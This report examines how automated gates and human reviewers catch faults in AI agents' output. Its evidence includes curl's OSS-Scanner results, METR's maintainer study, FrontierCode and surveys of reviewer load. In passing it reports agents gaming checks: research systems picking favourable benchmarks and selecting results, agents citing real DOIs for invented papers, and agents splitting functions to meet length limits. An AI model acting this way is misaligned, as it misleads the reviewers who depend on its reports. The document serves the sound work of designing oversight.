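A reproducer can leave questions about a claimed vulnerability unanswered, as reports sent to curl in November 2026 show. Curl had joined OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. The service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested fixes. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' first verdicts.

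| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

Of the 45 vulnerabilities that the service claimed to have found in curl, 41 were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but the maintainers have to judge whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability. That depends on whether an attacker could trigger it in realistic use and gain something from it. Curl had also recently begun to treat far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so some of the other 36 real problems might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

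The completely wrong finding described curl's correct behaviour as the fault, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. A reproducer based on the same misunderstanding could fail on the correct program and pass on the broken one, so a gate could have approved the harmful fix.

### Citations

An executable check can determine whether a cited source exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

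To check that cited sources exist, a gate extracts each reference and searches a public index for its DOI or title. It should then compare the title, authors and year with the index entry, because an agent can attach a real DOI to an invented paper. A source missing from the index is weaker evidence of fabrication than a missing package, because no index covers every book, government report and old article. The gate should mark a reference it can't find as unresolved until someone has searched for it elsewhere.

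Looking up sources finds invented ones. Basu's system caught most invented web addresses by opening them, and a gate can also apply the DOI rule from Kuznetsov and colleagues. Neither study shows how often current agents invent references.

A real source can contain the right words without supporting the claim. Suppose an agent writes that an AI service found 45 vulnerabilities in curl and cites Stenberg's post about OSS-Scanner. The post quotes an email whose subject line announces 45 security vulnerabilities, so a gate that searched for the phrase would pass the citation. But according to the post, the maintainers confirmed only five, which contradicts the agent's claim.

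The small model that extracted settings from physics papers almost never invented a quotation, but it sometimes drew a wrong number from a real quotation. A sentence that summarises a whole paper leaves more room for error than a number does.

A source can also be real and relevant but no longer valid. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. GPT-4o is now old, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. A look-up can also catch this failure if the index records retractions.

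The best way to check whether a source supports a claim is probably to make the check easier for a person. The agent can submit the exact passage behind each claim, and the gate can confirm that the passage occurs in the source. The reviewer then reads the claim and the passage side by side, with enough of the surrounding text to notice a case like the curl email. A language model can suggest which pairs to read first.

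### Claims with little or nothing to run

For some claims, even a cooperative agent has nothing decisive to submit.

| Claim | What is missing | What a gate can still check |
|---|---|---|
| "This is what you wanted" | An oracle | Examples that the requester has approved |
| "This design is better" | An agreed measure, and time | Speed, memory use and size |
| "No harm will follow" | Access to everything the change affects, and time | Known hazards |
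| "Nothing was overlooked" | A finite set of cases | Whether the agent opened every file on a list |

**What the requester wanted.** A manager asks an agent to remove inactive customers from a mailing list. The agent removes everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year and writes a test confirming that no such customer remains. The test passes, but the agent has also removed people who read every newsletter, whom the manager wanted to keep. Checking whether the agent did what the manager wanted requires knowing the manager's intent, which nobody had written down.

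Sometimes the requester hasn't thought about the question, so the intent doesn't exist yet. That may be why Wang and colleagues could not judge many of the patches they examined. Expert checklists help, as with the deployment templates Zhang and colleagues scored, but someone has to write one for every task.

An agent can get part of the oracle by asking about specific cases before it starts. It could ask the manager, "This customer last bought something in 2024 but opened last week's newsletter. Should she stay on the list?" The manager's answer can then become the expected result of a test. These tests cover only the cases that someone thought to ask about, and people change their minds when they see the result.

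To judge whether a design is better, a gate can measure whether the program runs faster or uses less memory. It is harder to check whether other people will find the program easy to understand and extend, because they may not try for months.

Avigad and colleagues describe how mathematicians were writing a formal version of Maryna Viazovska's results on how densely spheres can fill space in higher dimensions when, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced its own version with AI. The original team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but found that this took more effort than it was worth and threw the code away. They continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

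The theorems were not seriously in doubt, so the work was valuable for what other mathematicians could build on it, and Lean doesn't check that. A team can set measurable substitutes, such as a maximum function length. An agent can satisfy that limit by cutting a long function into arbitrary pieces, which makes the code harder to follow.

Executable checks can't establish that a change will cause no harm. Curl's maintainers can't see how all of its users have set it up, so they can't test a change under every condition it will run in. Most teams have a smaller version of this problem. Other companies' programs may depend on their code, and an attacker may try something nobody on the team has imagined.

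A gate can test for known hazards, such as a plan that deletes a database. To catch other hazards, a team can release a change to a few users first and reverse it if something goes wrong. The limited release provides useful evidence, but only after someone has approved the change, and it reveals only harm that appears quickly. Some actions, such as emailing 10,000 customers, also cannot be reversed.

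If an agent had to read 40 files, a gate can check the log, as Smyth and colleagues did, to see whether it opened all 40. It can't check in the same way whether the agent found every fault in those files, because nobody has a complete list of the faults.

It is sometimes possible to estimate how many remain. Suppose two agents search the same code independently. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and 10 of the faults appear on both lists. The second agent found half of the first agent's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults there are. The estimated total is

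20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the agents found 25 different faults, so about five remain. But this estimate works only if the two agents tend to miss different faults. If they tend to miss the same ones, they might have 14 faults in common, and the estimated total would fall to about 21. They would have found 21 different faults, so the code would seem to have almost none left, however many faults neither agent can detect. The programs in the experiments by Knight and Leveson and by Ron and colleagues shared mistakes in this way. Stenberg sees something similar at curl, where different people run the same AI tools and send in duplicate reports.

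Claims of novelty have the same weakness. To show that an idea is new, an agent would have to rule out every earlier paper, including papers that describe the idea in different words. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that only 38 percent reported any method for checking novelty. They treat the figure as rough because novelty checking was harder to classify than code release.

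### Rice's theorem and the oracle problem

Some of these gaps are hard to close for two general reasons. A mathematical theorem limits what programs can determine about other programs, and in practice, it can be hard to know the right answer.

No checking program can correctly answer a question such as "Does this program ever delete a file?" for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any question about what a program does if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

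The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no program can always determine whether a given calculation will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file. To find out whether a calculation finishes, someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then deletes a file. That program deletes a file only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether it does. Turing proved that no program can always determine this, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same argument works for other behaviour if we replace the deletion with that behaviour.

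For gates, this rules out a check of behaviour that is right about every possible program and never returns "unresolved". It leaves plenty of useful options:

- A gate can accept some false rejections, as a strict type checker does when it rejects a program that would have worked.
- It can accept some misses, as a test suite does.
- It can stop after a time limit and return "unresolved".
- It can require the agent to supply a proof about its particular program. Checking a given proof is a much easier task than deciding the question for any program, and the theorem doesn't forbid it.

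The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a gate could try them all, but the number is usually far too large. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Exhaustive testing is easy when the range of inputs is small. For example, a gate could run the leap-year function on every year from 1 to 9,999 in a moment.

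But those 9,999 results are useful only if the gate has a correct list of leap years to check them against. This is the oracle problem. A faster computer doesn't solve it, and even simple programs can have it. If a program predicts next month's sales, a gate can easily run it today, but nobody will know the right answer until next month.

Programmers often get around part of the problem by checking a property that any right answer must have. Nobody may know the best order for a van to visit 200 addresses, but a check can confirm that the route visits each address once and is shorter than the current one. A route that passes could still be far from the best, and the driver might object to it for a reason the check doesn't cover.

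In everyday work, the oracle problem probably limits gates more than Rice's theorem does. OpenAI's auditors found tests that required features the task description never mentioned, and Caddy's bug report left out the order of the addresses. In both cases, the instructions did not fully specify what counted as correct, but the program was not too complicated to analyse.

### Do gates distract reviewers or free them?

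Some researchers worry that automatic checks draw attention towards whatever is easy to measure. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, lists "optimization for metrics over understanding" among the dangers of research by AI agents. Mo cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two systems that automate research. It found, among other faults, that the systems chose favourable benchmarks and selected results after seeing how they turned out. Such faults are easy to miss in the finished paper, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. A check that recomputed the reported accuracy would confirm the number, and a reviewer who saw it pass might be less likely to ask why the agent had chosen that benchmark.

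Avigad and colleagues have a similar concern about mathematics. When OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof left little doubt that the result was correct. Many mathematicians were still angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and credited ideas. Some also worried that attention to correctness alone discouraged the understanding that the problem's prize was meant to encourage.

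A dispute over earlier OpenAI papers was also about more than correctness. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its results, while a critic wanted it to meet the same academic standards as other researchers. A proof checker can confirm the results, but it cannot check whether a paper credits earlier work fairly.

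The reply is that gates handle the tedious part of checking, which leaves people more time for the rest. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes this case for Lean, arguing that it reduces repeated manual checking, lets mathematicians concentrate on research, and allows people who have never met to contribute to the same proof. Avigad and colleagues largely agree. They object to producing formal proofs that nobody can use, but they hope AI systems will test their own reasoning against Lean as they work and discard the mistakes. Mo also wants automatic checks, with people reading samples of the work and every high-stakes claim.

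Both arguments rest more on examples than on measurements of how reviewers spend their time. Curl is a particularly useful example because the quality of its reports improved so much within a year. Its maintainers no longer waste their days on crashes that never happened, as supporters of gates would hope. But so many more reports arrived that the maintainers lost the time they had saved.

According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the curl project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025 and quickly dismissed most of them. By October 2026 it had received hundreds within a few months, and Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess. When a report includes a working reproducer for a real bug, maintainers still have to decide whether the bug matters, which is harder than closing a false report of a crash.

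Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the main maintainers as strained and overloaded. Since October 26, curl has required people to submit reports of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had turned out to be below high severity.

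## What human reviewers catch and what review costs

Human reviewers also have a detection rate and a false rejection rate. Both are hard to measure in everyday work because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real change. Researchers can instead give reviewers programs with known faults, or have maintainers judge changes that their own projects already accepted.

### Reading code compared with testing it

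In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs that other people had written. The professionals worked for NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation and averaged ten years' experience. Basili and Selby's 1985 report on the same experiment describes four programs with 34 known faults, most of them mistakes from the original development. Each person checked three of the programs.

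Everyone used three techniques. Take the faulty leap-year function, which tests only for divisibility by 4:

- In code reading, a person works out what each small piece of code does, combines the pieces and compares the result with the specification. The reader would see that the function has no exception for years like 1900.
- In functional testing, a person chooses inputs from the specification, including borderline cases. The calendar rule makes 1900 an obvious choice.
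- In structural testing, a person reads the code and adds tests until every statement has run. A single test with 2024 could run the whole function and miss the fault.

| Group | Faults found | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Most by reading, fewest by structural testing | Most by reading |
| One student group | Reading and functional testing equal, structural testing behind | No difference |
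| Other student group | No difference | No difference |

So reading did at least as well as testing in every group, and better among experienced people. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*, a research summary that draws partly on this experiment, reports that inspection finds about 80 percent more faults per hour than testing. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* gives figures from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory of 3.3 defects per hour for inspection and 1.8 for testing. The two ratios are almost the same and both involve NASA, so they may not be independent evidence.

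Reading found more interface faults, which occur where parts of a program connect, while functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. The search page that overrode an agent's new limit of 20,000 results is a modern example of an interface fault.

Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found, and functional testers gave the least accurate. So someone who has only watched tests pass may badly misjudge how many faults remain.

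The results show what careful reading can achieve. The participants had small programs and a systematic method, whereas a reviewer with a large pull request may only skim it. On the other hand, none of Basili and Selby's programs contained comments, which usually help a reader. The hourly figures compare people with people, but a gate can rerun a test in seconds once somebody has written it.

### Spotting invented packages and functions

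None of the human studies discussed here measured how often reviewers notice an invented package or function. Reviewers probably miss many, because some of the invented names in Churilov's study differ from a real one by a single character, and an invented argument such as `punctuation_pattern` looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the library well. A careful reviewer would have to look up each name, as a gate does.

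A team could measure its own reviewers' detection rate by adding known faults to some changes and recording which ones the reviewers find. The sample has to contain enough faults, and Jarmak's example for automatic graders applies equally to people. If 2 percent of items are defective, a natural sample of 100 contains only two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests a sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items.

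Even a sample with 40 defects gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 35 to 65 percent. The false rejection rate from such a sample also needs adjusting, because borderline items are much more common in it than in daily work.

### Would maintainers merge a change that passes?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three Python projects from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 patches by people. Most of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

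The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. For each patch, they said whether they would accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. They could not run the usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

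The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, or about 32 of 47, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all benchmark problems, the share of solutions they would merge was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed. The gap varied widely between projects.

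| Project | Maintainers | Gap between passing tests and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 2 | 18.3 points |
| Sphinx (documentation) | 1 | 23.3 points |
| pytest (testing) | 1 | 43.1 points |

With only one or two reviewers per project, the gap may partly reflect how strict each person was.

METR sorted the refusals into bad code quality, damage to other code, failure to solve the problem and a small "other" category. The Decoder, an AI news site, points out that many were for functional errors. Better tests might have caught some of those, as PatchDiff did. But Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11 percent of passing patches were wrong, which is well below METR's refusal rate. That rate also includes correct code that maintainers did not want in that form.

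The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Reviewers accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's failures were only about code quality, whereas Sonnet's patches had often failed the tests. This resembles Jouini's "failure promotion", except that a person did the later check.

METR also looked for the opposite mistake, a good patch that the tests reject. Among 31 failed patches for 27 problems, maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit found over-specific tests much more often, but it covered problems that its model had struggled with. METR's set was not random either, so neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary work.

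Maintainers rejected 32 percent of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. If every merged patch counts as good, this is the false rejection rate, but with so few patches the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 46 percent. It may also be higher than in normal review, because the maintainers were judging old changes without their usual tools. They rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections were probably over small points.

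By coincidence, the tests that Claude Opus 5 wrote for *SWEPatchTest* also rejected about a third of correct patches. A maintainer who requests changes explains what is wrong, so the author can fix the patch and resubmit it, but a faulty test may lead an agent to add a feature that nobody asked for.

According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' standard. Both figures rest on a narrow range of tasks, but the difference shows that tests can greatly overstate how much work a model can finish.

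METR draws limited conclusions about the models. The models had one attempt at each patch, without the chance human contributors normally get to respond to feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. Newer models may also do better. The maintainers recorded how long each review took, but METR doesn't report those times in its account of the results.

### What maintainers want besides correct code

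Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging them. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Others, such as readability, only affect the score.

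| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests, sometimes after a language model adapts them to the change |
| Other code still works, and the project's build and style checks pass | Runs commands |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits the files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
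| The code suits the project | Asks a language model to judge it against a written criterion |

FrontierCode measures models against criteria that maintainers wrote, but the maintainers do not read each submission. The results therefore don't show how well human reviewers find faults.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. Kimi K3 scored 17.7 percent.

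These percentages are average scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, while one that meets them all can still lose points for lesser faults. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 45.5 percent therefore means that at least 45.5 percent of its changes met every blocking criterion.

One task from the first version shows why tests can miss a reason to reject a change. The maintainers of a C++ project wanted a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was what the maintainers wanted, so neither tests nor differential testing would find a fault.

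But the change assumes that `LOG_WARNING` will always write to that stream. If somebody later makes the function send warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning. The maintainers treated correct use of the function as a blocking criterion, so Claude Opus 4.8's version failed.

METR and Cognition describe several other reasons for refusing a change that the gates discussed so far would miss:

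- The code is longer or harder to read than it needs to be.
- It writes something new where the project already has a suitable function.
- It ignores a convention that the project follows but has never written down as a rule.
- Its design will make later changes harder.

A team can turn some of these reasons into rules once it knows about them. For example, a checker could reject any direct use of the error stream for warnings. A rule about a particular function like this is much easier to write than a rule about good design. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, suggests collecting the changes that reviewers refused and writing rules for recurring problems, and estimates that a senior engineer can write one in an afternoon.

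Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls "thoroughness". If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test could catch a missed second fix only if someone thought to test that part. A reviewer who knows the project might remember that the second part exists.

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task writing down their judgement as criteria, so the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. That included trying to pass the criteria with wrong solutions and looking for correct solutions that the criteria would reject. A company could not do this for every change, though it might do it once for a set of rules that apply to all changes.

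FrontierCode also shows that people miss faults. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. The audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. In one audit, an agent discovered a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Curl's maintainers had likewise accepted the faulty code that Anthropic's service later flagged. Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the same reviewers had caught.

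Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from learning the answers, so outsiders can't check the grading in full. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels an intermediate version "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

### The load on reviewers in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers software work at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. It uses data on about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton, who are economists at Harvard, compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. This method assumes that the companies would have followed similar trends without the tools.

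| Measure | Change after adopting coding assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved code changes | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

Assistants suggest code while a person writes, whereas agents carry out larger tasks by themselves. All three increases for agents were statistically significant, compared with only one of the three for assistants.

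The companies did not finish correspondingly more work. They completed slightly more tasks and projects after adopting agents, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to a bottleneck in code review, since reviews took longer, received more comments and more often led to revisions.

News reports have said that review time rose 49 percent. According to Cross's account of a November update to the paper, that figure is the increase in the time from opening a pull request to merging it. A change that waits two days for a ten-minute review counts as two days, so the figure doesn't measure how many more hours reviewers worked.

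Cross also reports that the share of pull requests where a reviewer formally asked for changes nearly doubled from 13 percent. Since the number of pull requests rose by 23 percent, reviewers would have asked for changes on up to about two and a half times as many. This suggests that they had much more to do, but it doesn't show whether the agents' code was worse or the reviewers had become stricter.

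*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points to the same kind of bottleneck, finding that the gains from AI shrink between writing software and releasing it. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI work would achieve nothing without more human work, so 0.25 means that neither easily replaces the other.

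Engineers also describe review as a bottleneck. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey.

- 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.
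- 67 percent said that pull requests had become larger.
- 38 percent said that review had become slower since they adopted AI, while 25 percent said it had become faster.
- 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI tool for reviewing code and benefits from a shortage of human reviewers, so the 45 percent figure deserves some caution. However, the finding is consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, which record activity instead of opinions.

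The survey also gives reason to doubt that this manual review is thorough. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones, and 58 percent said they understood the purpose but not every detail. Just 22 percent said their organisations track defects that get past review, so most would find it hard to tell if their reviewers were missing more defects.

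### Does a green check make reviewers less careful?

GitHub shows a green mark beside a change that has passed its automatic checks. A reviewer who sees it might read the code less carefully. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automatic system's result without checking it.

In the LeadDev survey, 11 percent of respondents said they mostly check whether AI-written code runs and passes its tests, which fits this worry. A reviewer who does only that adds almost nothing if the gate has already run the tests. But the survey doesn't show whether the green mark caused this behaviour. These respondents may have too many changes to read, or may not know the code well enough to do more.

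METR's study is evidence on the other side, because maintainers refused half or more of the AI patches that they knew had passed a test-based grader. They might have refused even more without knowing this, but the study can't show whether they would have, because it had no comparison group that wasn't told. METR also paid a bonus to maintainers whose reviews their peers rated highly, which few reviewers get in daily work.

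In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for signs of growing complacency among 669 developers in 103 code repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Taken alone, these changes would look like strong evidence that people had stopped reading carefully.

But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active, and their reviews changed in the same way, so the cause seems to be a wider trend in software development. Developers who worked with agents wrote change descriptions that were 76.8 percent longer, and their testing improved slightly. People in the control group could still have used AI privately to write or review code, so the comparison is imperfect.

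Awan's faster reviews and the longer review times at the companies Chen and Stratton studied may both be accurate. The two studies cover different groups of developers, and the 49 percent figure includes waiting, so a change could wait longer and then be read more quickly. Chen and Stratton also found more comments and more requests for changes, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in reviewers' care, at least at those companies.

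None of these studies isolates the effect of the green mark. A direct experiment would give reviewers changes with known faults that the tests do not cover, and show the mark in a random half of the reviews. If the mark reduced the detection rate from 50 to 40 percent, the experiment would need about 390 reviews in each group to have a good chance of finding the effect.

The studies also don't cover approval prompts, in which an agent asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. A person may see dozens of these in a day, each with much less to read than a pull request, so METR's results are weak evidence of how carefully people answer them.

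The evidence so far does not show that passing checks make reviewers careless, but it is too indirect to rule out a substantial effect. The risk is greatest for faults that no check covers, because only the reviewer can still catch them.

### Which faults gates and reviewers find

In the table below, an asterisk marks an entry based on a measurement. The other entries are inferences from how the check or the review works. The asterisks in the last column do not mark detection rates, because the studies of reviewers show what people can find or judge but not what share of such faults they would stop in ordinary work.

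| Fault | Most suitable gate | What the gate finds | What reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Registry look-up | Almost all, until someone registers the name* | Unknown, and they would have to look the name up |
| Invented function or argument | Type checker | Some, depending heavily on the library* | Unknown, but easier for people who know the library |
| Malformed record | Schema validator | Every breach of a written rule | Probably few in long records |
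| False value in a valid record | Look-up or comparison with the source | Most values that have a standard form | Some, if they check the source |
| Deployment that the cloud provider would reject | Dry run, then trial deployment | Many* | Probably few of the invented identifiers |
| Wrong behaviour | Tests | Most wrong patches, with many false rejections* | Some that tests miss, especially where parts of a program connect* |
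| Unintended change in behaviour | Differential testing | Many differences, including intended ones* | About a third of the differences in one sample were clear enough to judge* |
| False report | Re-run or comparison with a log | Most false claims about logged actions, in simulated tests* | Unknown |
| Code that doesn't suit the project | Style checker | Only breaches of written rules | Some, though maintainers also refuse good changes* |
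| Work that misreads the request | Examples approved by the requester | Only the cases in the examples | Depends on whether they know what the requester wanted |

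## Combining gates with human review

Every gate and every reviewer misses some faults, so it makes sense to run several gates and then have a person review the work. If an artifact has to pass every gate, their order doesn't affect which artifacts get through. It does affect how much work the checking takes, because later gates don't check artifacts that an earlier gate has stopped.

### Which gate to run first

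The gate to run first is the one with the lowest value of

cost per artifact / chance of rejecting an artifact.

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that ordering gates by this ratio gives the lowest average cost if their verdicts are independent. The proof compares two neighbouring gates, A and B, with costs a and b and chances of rejecting r and s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per artifact, and B first costs b + (1 − s)a, so A should go first if a/r is less than b/s. Any order that breaks this rule has two neighbouring gates the wrong way round, and swapping them lowers the cost.

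Suppose a dry run takes 60 seconds and rejects 10 percent of changes, while the tests take 90 seconds and reject 30 percent. The dry run takes 600 seconds per rejected change and the tests take 300, so the tests should go first even though they take longer to run. That order takes an average of 132 seconds per change (90 + 0.7 × 60), compared with 141 seconds (60 + 0.9 × 90) for the reverse order.

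*Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) describes this rule for database searches and points out that it is optimal only when the running times and pass rates are known exactly. A team can estimate both from its gates' logs.

Real gates are rarely independent. For example, a type checker also reports missing modules, so it finds less after a registry look-up has run. Suppose the type checker would reject 80 of 1,000 changes, but the look-up has already stopped 50 of those. The type checker then rejects only 30 of the remaining 950, or about 3 percent instead of 8, and may belong later in the sequence. To get such figures, a team has to run every gate on a sample of changes without stopping at the first failure. At each step, it can then pick the gate with the lowest ratio, counting only the changes that the gates already chosen would let through. This method is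 sensible but no longer guaranteed to find the best order.

Some gates also need another gate's output. A policy check may read the plan that a dry run produces, and tests need a program that compiles. The simplest solution is to treat such a pair as one gate, with one estimate of the resources it uses and one of its chance of rejecting the work.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 200 are bad: 50 name something that doesn't exist, 50 will not deploy and 100 do the wrong thing. The team runs three gates:

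- A registry look-up catches 90 percent of the invented names and rejects 1 percent of good changes.
- A dry run catches 60 percent of the changes that will not deploy and rejects 3 percent of good changes.
- Tests catch 50 percent of the changes that do the wrong thing and reject 5 percent of good changes.

Each gate catches only its own kind of fault. About 730 of the 800 good changes pass all three gates (800 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95). Reviewers then catch 60 percent of the bad changes they see, whatever the fault.

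| Change | Submitted | Stopped by gates | Reach review | Escape review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names something nonexistent | 50 | 45 | 5 | 2 |
| Will not deploy | 50 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| Does the wrong thing | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| All bad changes | 200 | 125 | 75 | 30 |
| Good changes | 800 | 70 | 730 | |

With gates, about 805 changes reach review, and 75 of them are bad, so the bad share falls from 20 percent to about 9. At 20 minutes per change, review takes 268 hours instead of 333. Of the bad changes, 30 get past review, compared with 80 without gates. Two thirds of those 30 do the wrong thing, so better tests would help more than a better look-up. The gates also reject 70 good changes by mistake, more than a third of all the changes they reject.

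Now suppose that passing checks make reviewers less careful, and they catch 40 percent of bad changes instead of 60. Then 45 escape instead of 30, which is still far fewer than the 80 that escape with review alone. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, 75 would escape, slightly fewer than with review alone. With these numbers, using both gates and review works much better than using either alone.

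The order of the gates hardly matters here because each gate rejects less than a tenth of the changes. If the look-up takes 5 seconds, the dry run 60 and the tests 90, the best order takes about 142 seconds per change and the worst about 149. The person should still come last under the ordering rule, because a reviewer who spends 1,200 seconds per change and rejects 12 percent has a ratio of time to rejection rate of 10,000, ten times that of the tests.

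### Checks before approval at Google and Bloomberg

Companies already combine gates and approval in *migrations*, in which they make the same kind of change throughout a large code base. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe one that replaced 32-bit identification numbers with 64-bit ones, because a growing system can run out of the shorter kind. A language model edited each file, and the edit then had to pass six checks:

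1. The model returned an answer.
2. The edit changed more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The file was still valid code, and its structure differed from the original.
4. The model, when asked, agreed that the change was necessary.
5. The program compiled.
6. The existing tests passed.

The checks run in order of the resources they need, from least to most, and stop at the first failure. The fourth is only a model's opinion. If an edit fails, a developer changes the file by hand. If it passes, developers review it and send it to the code's owners for approval. In twelve months, three developers completed 39 of these migrations with 595 code changes, and the model generated about 74 percent of the changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

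*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares two migrations with very different checks. When migrating C++ projects to a new build system, the software compiled each project and ran its tests before opening a pull request. When migrating Python packages, it checked the packaging and confirmed that programs could still display their help pages. A wrong dependency could pass those checks and cause a failure only when the owners ran the program.

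| Outcome after at least two months | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Developers merged 81 percent of the C++ changes they decided on, but only 33 percent of the Python ones. The stronger checks probably explain part of this difference. However, the C++ projects were also more alike, and the C++ campaign started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews.

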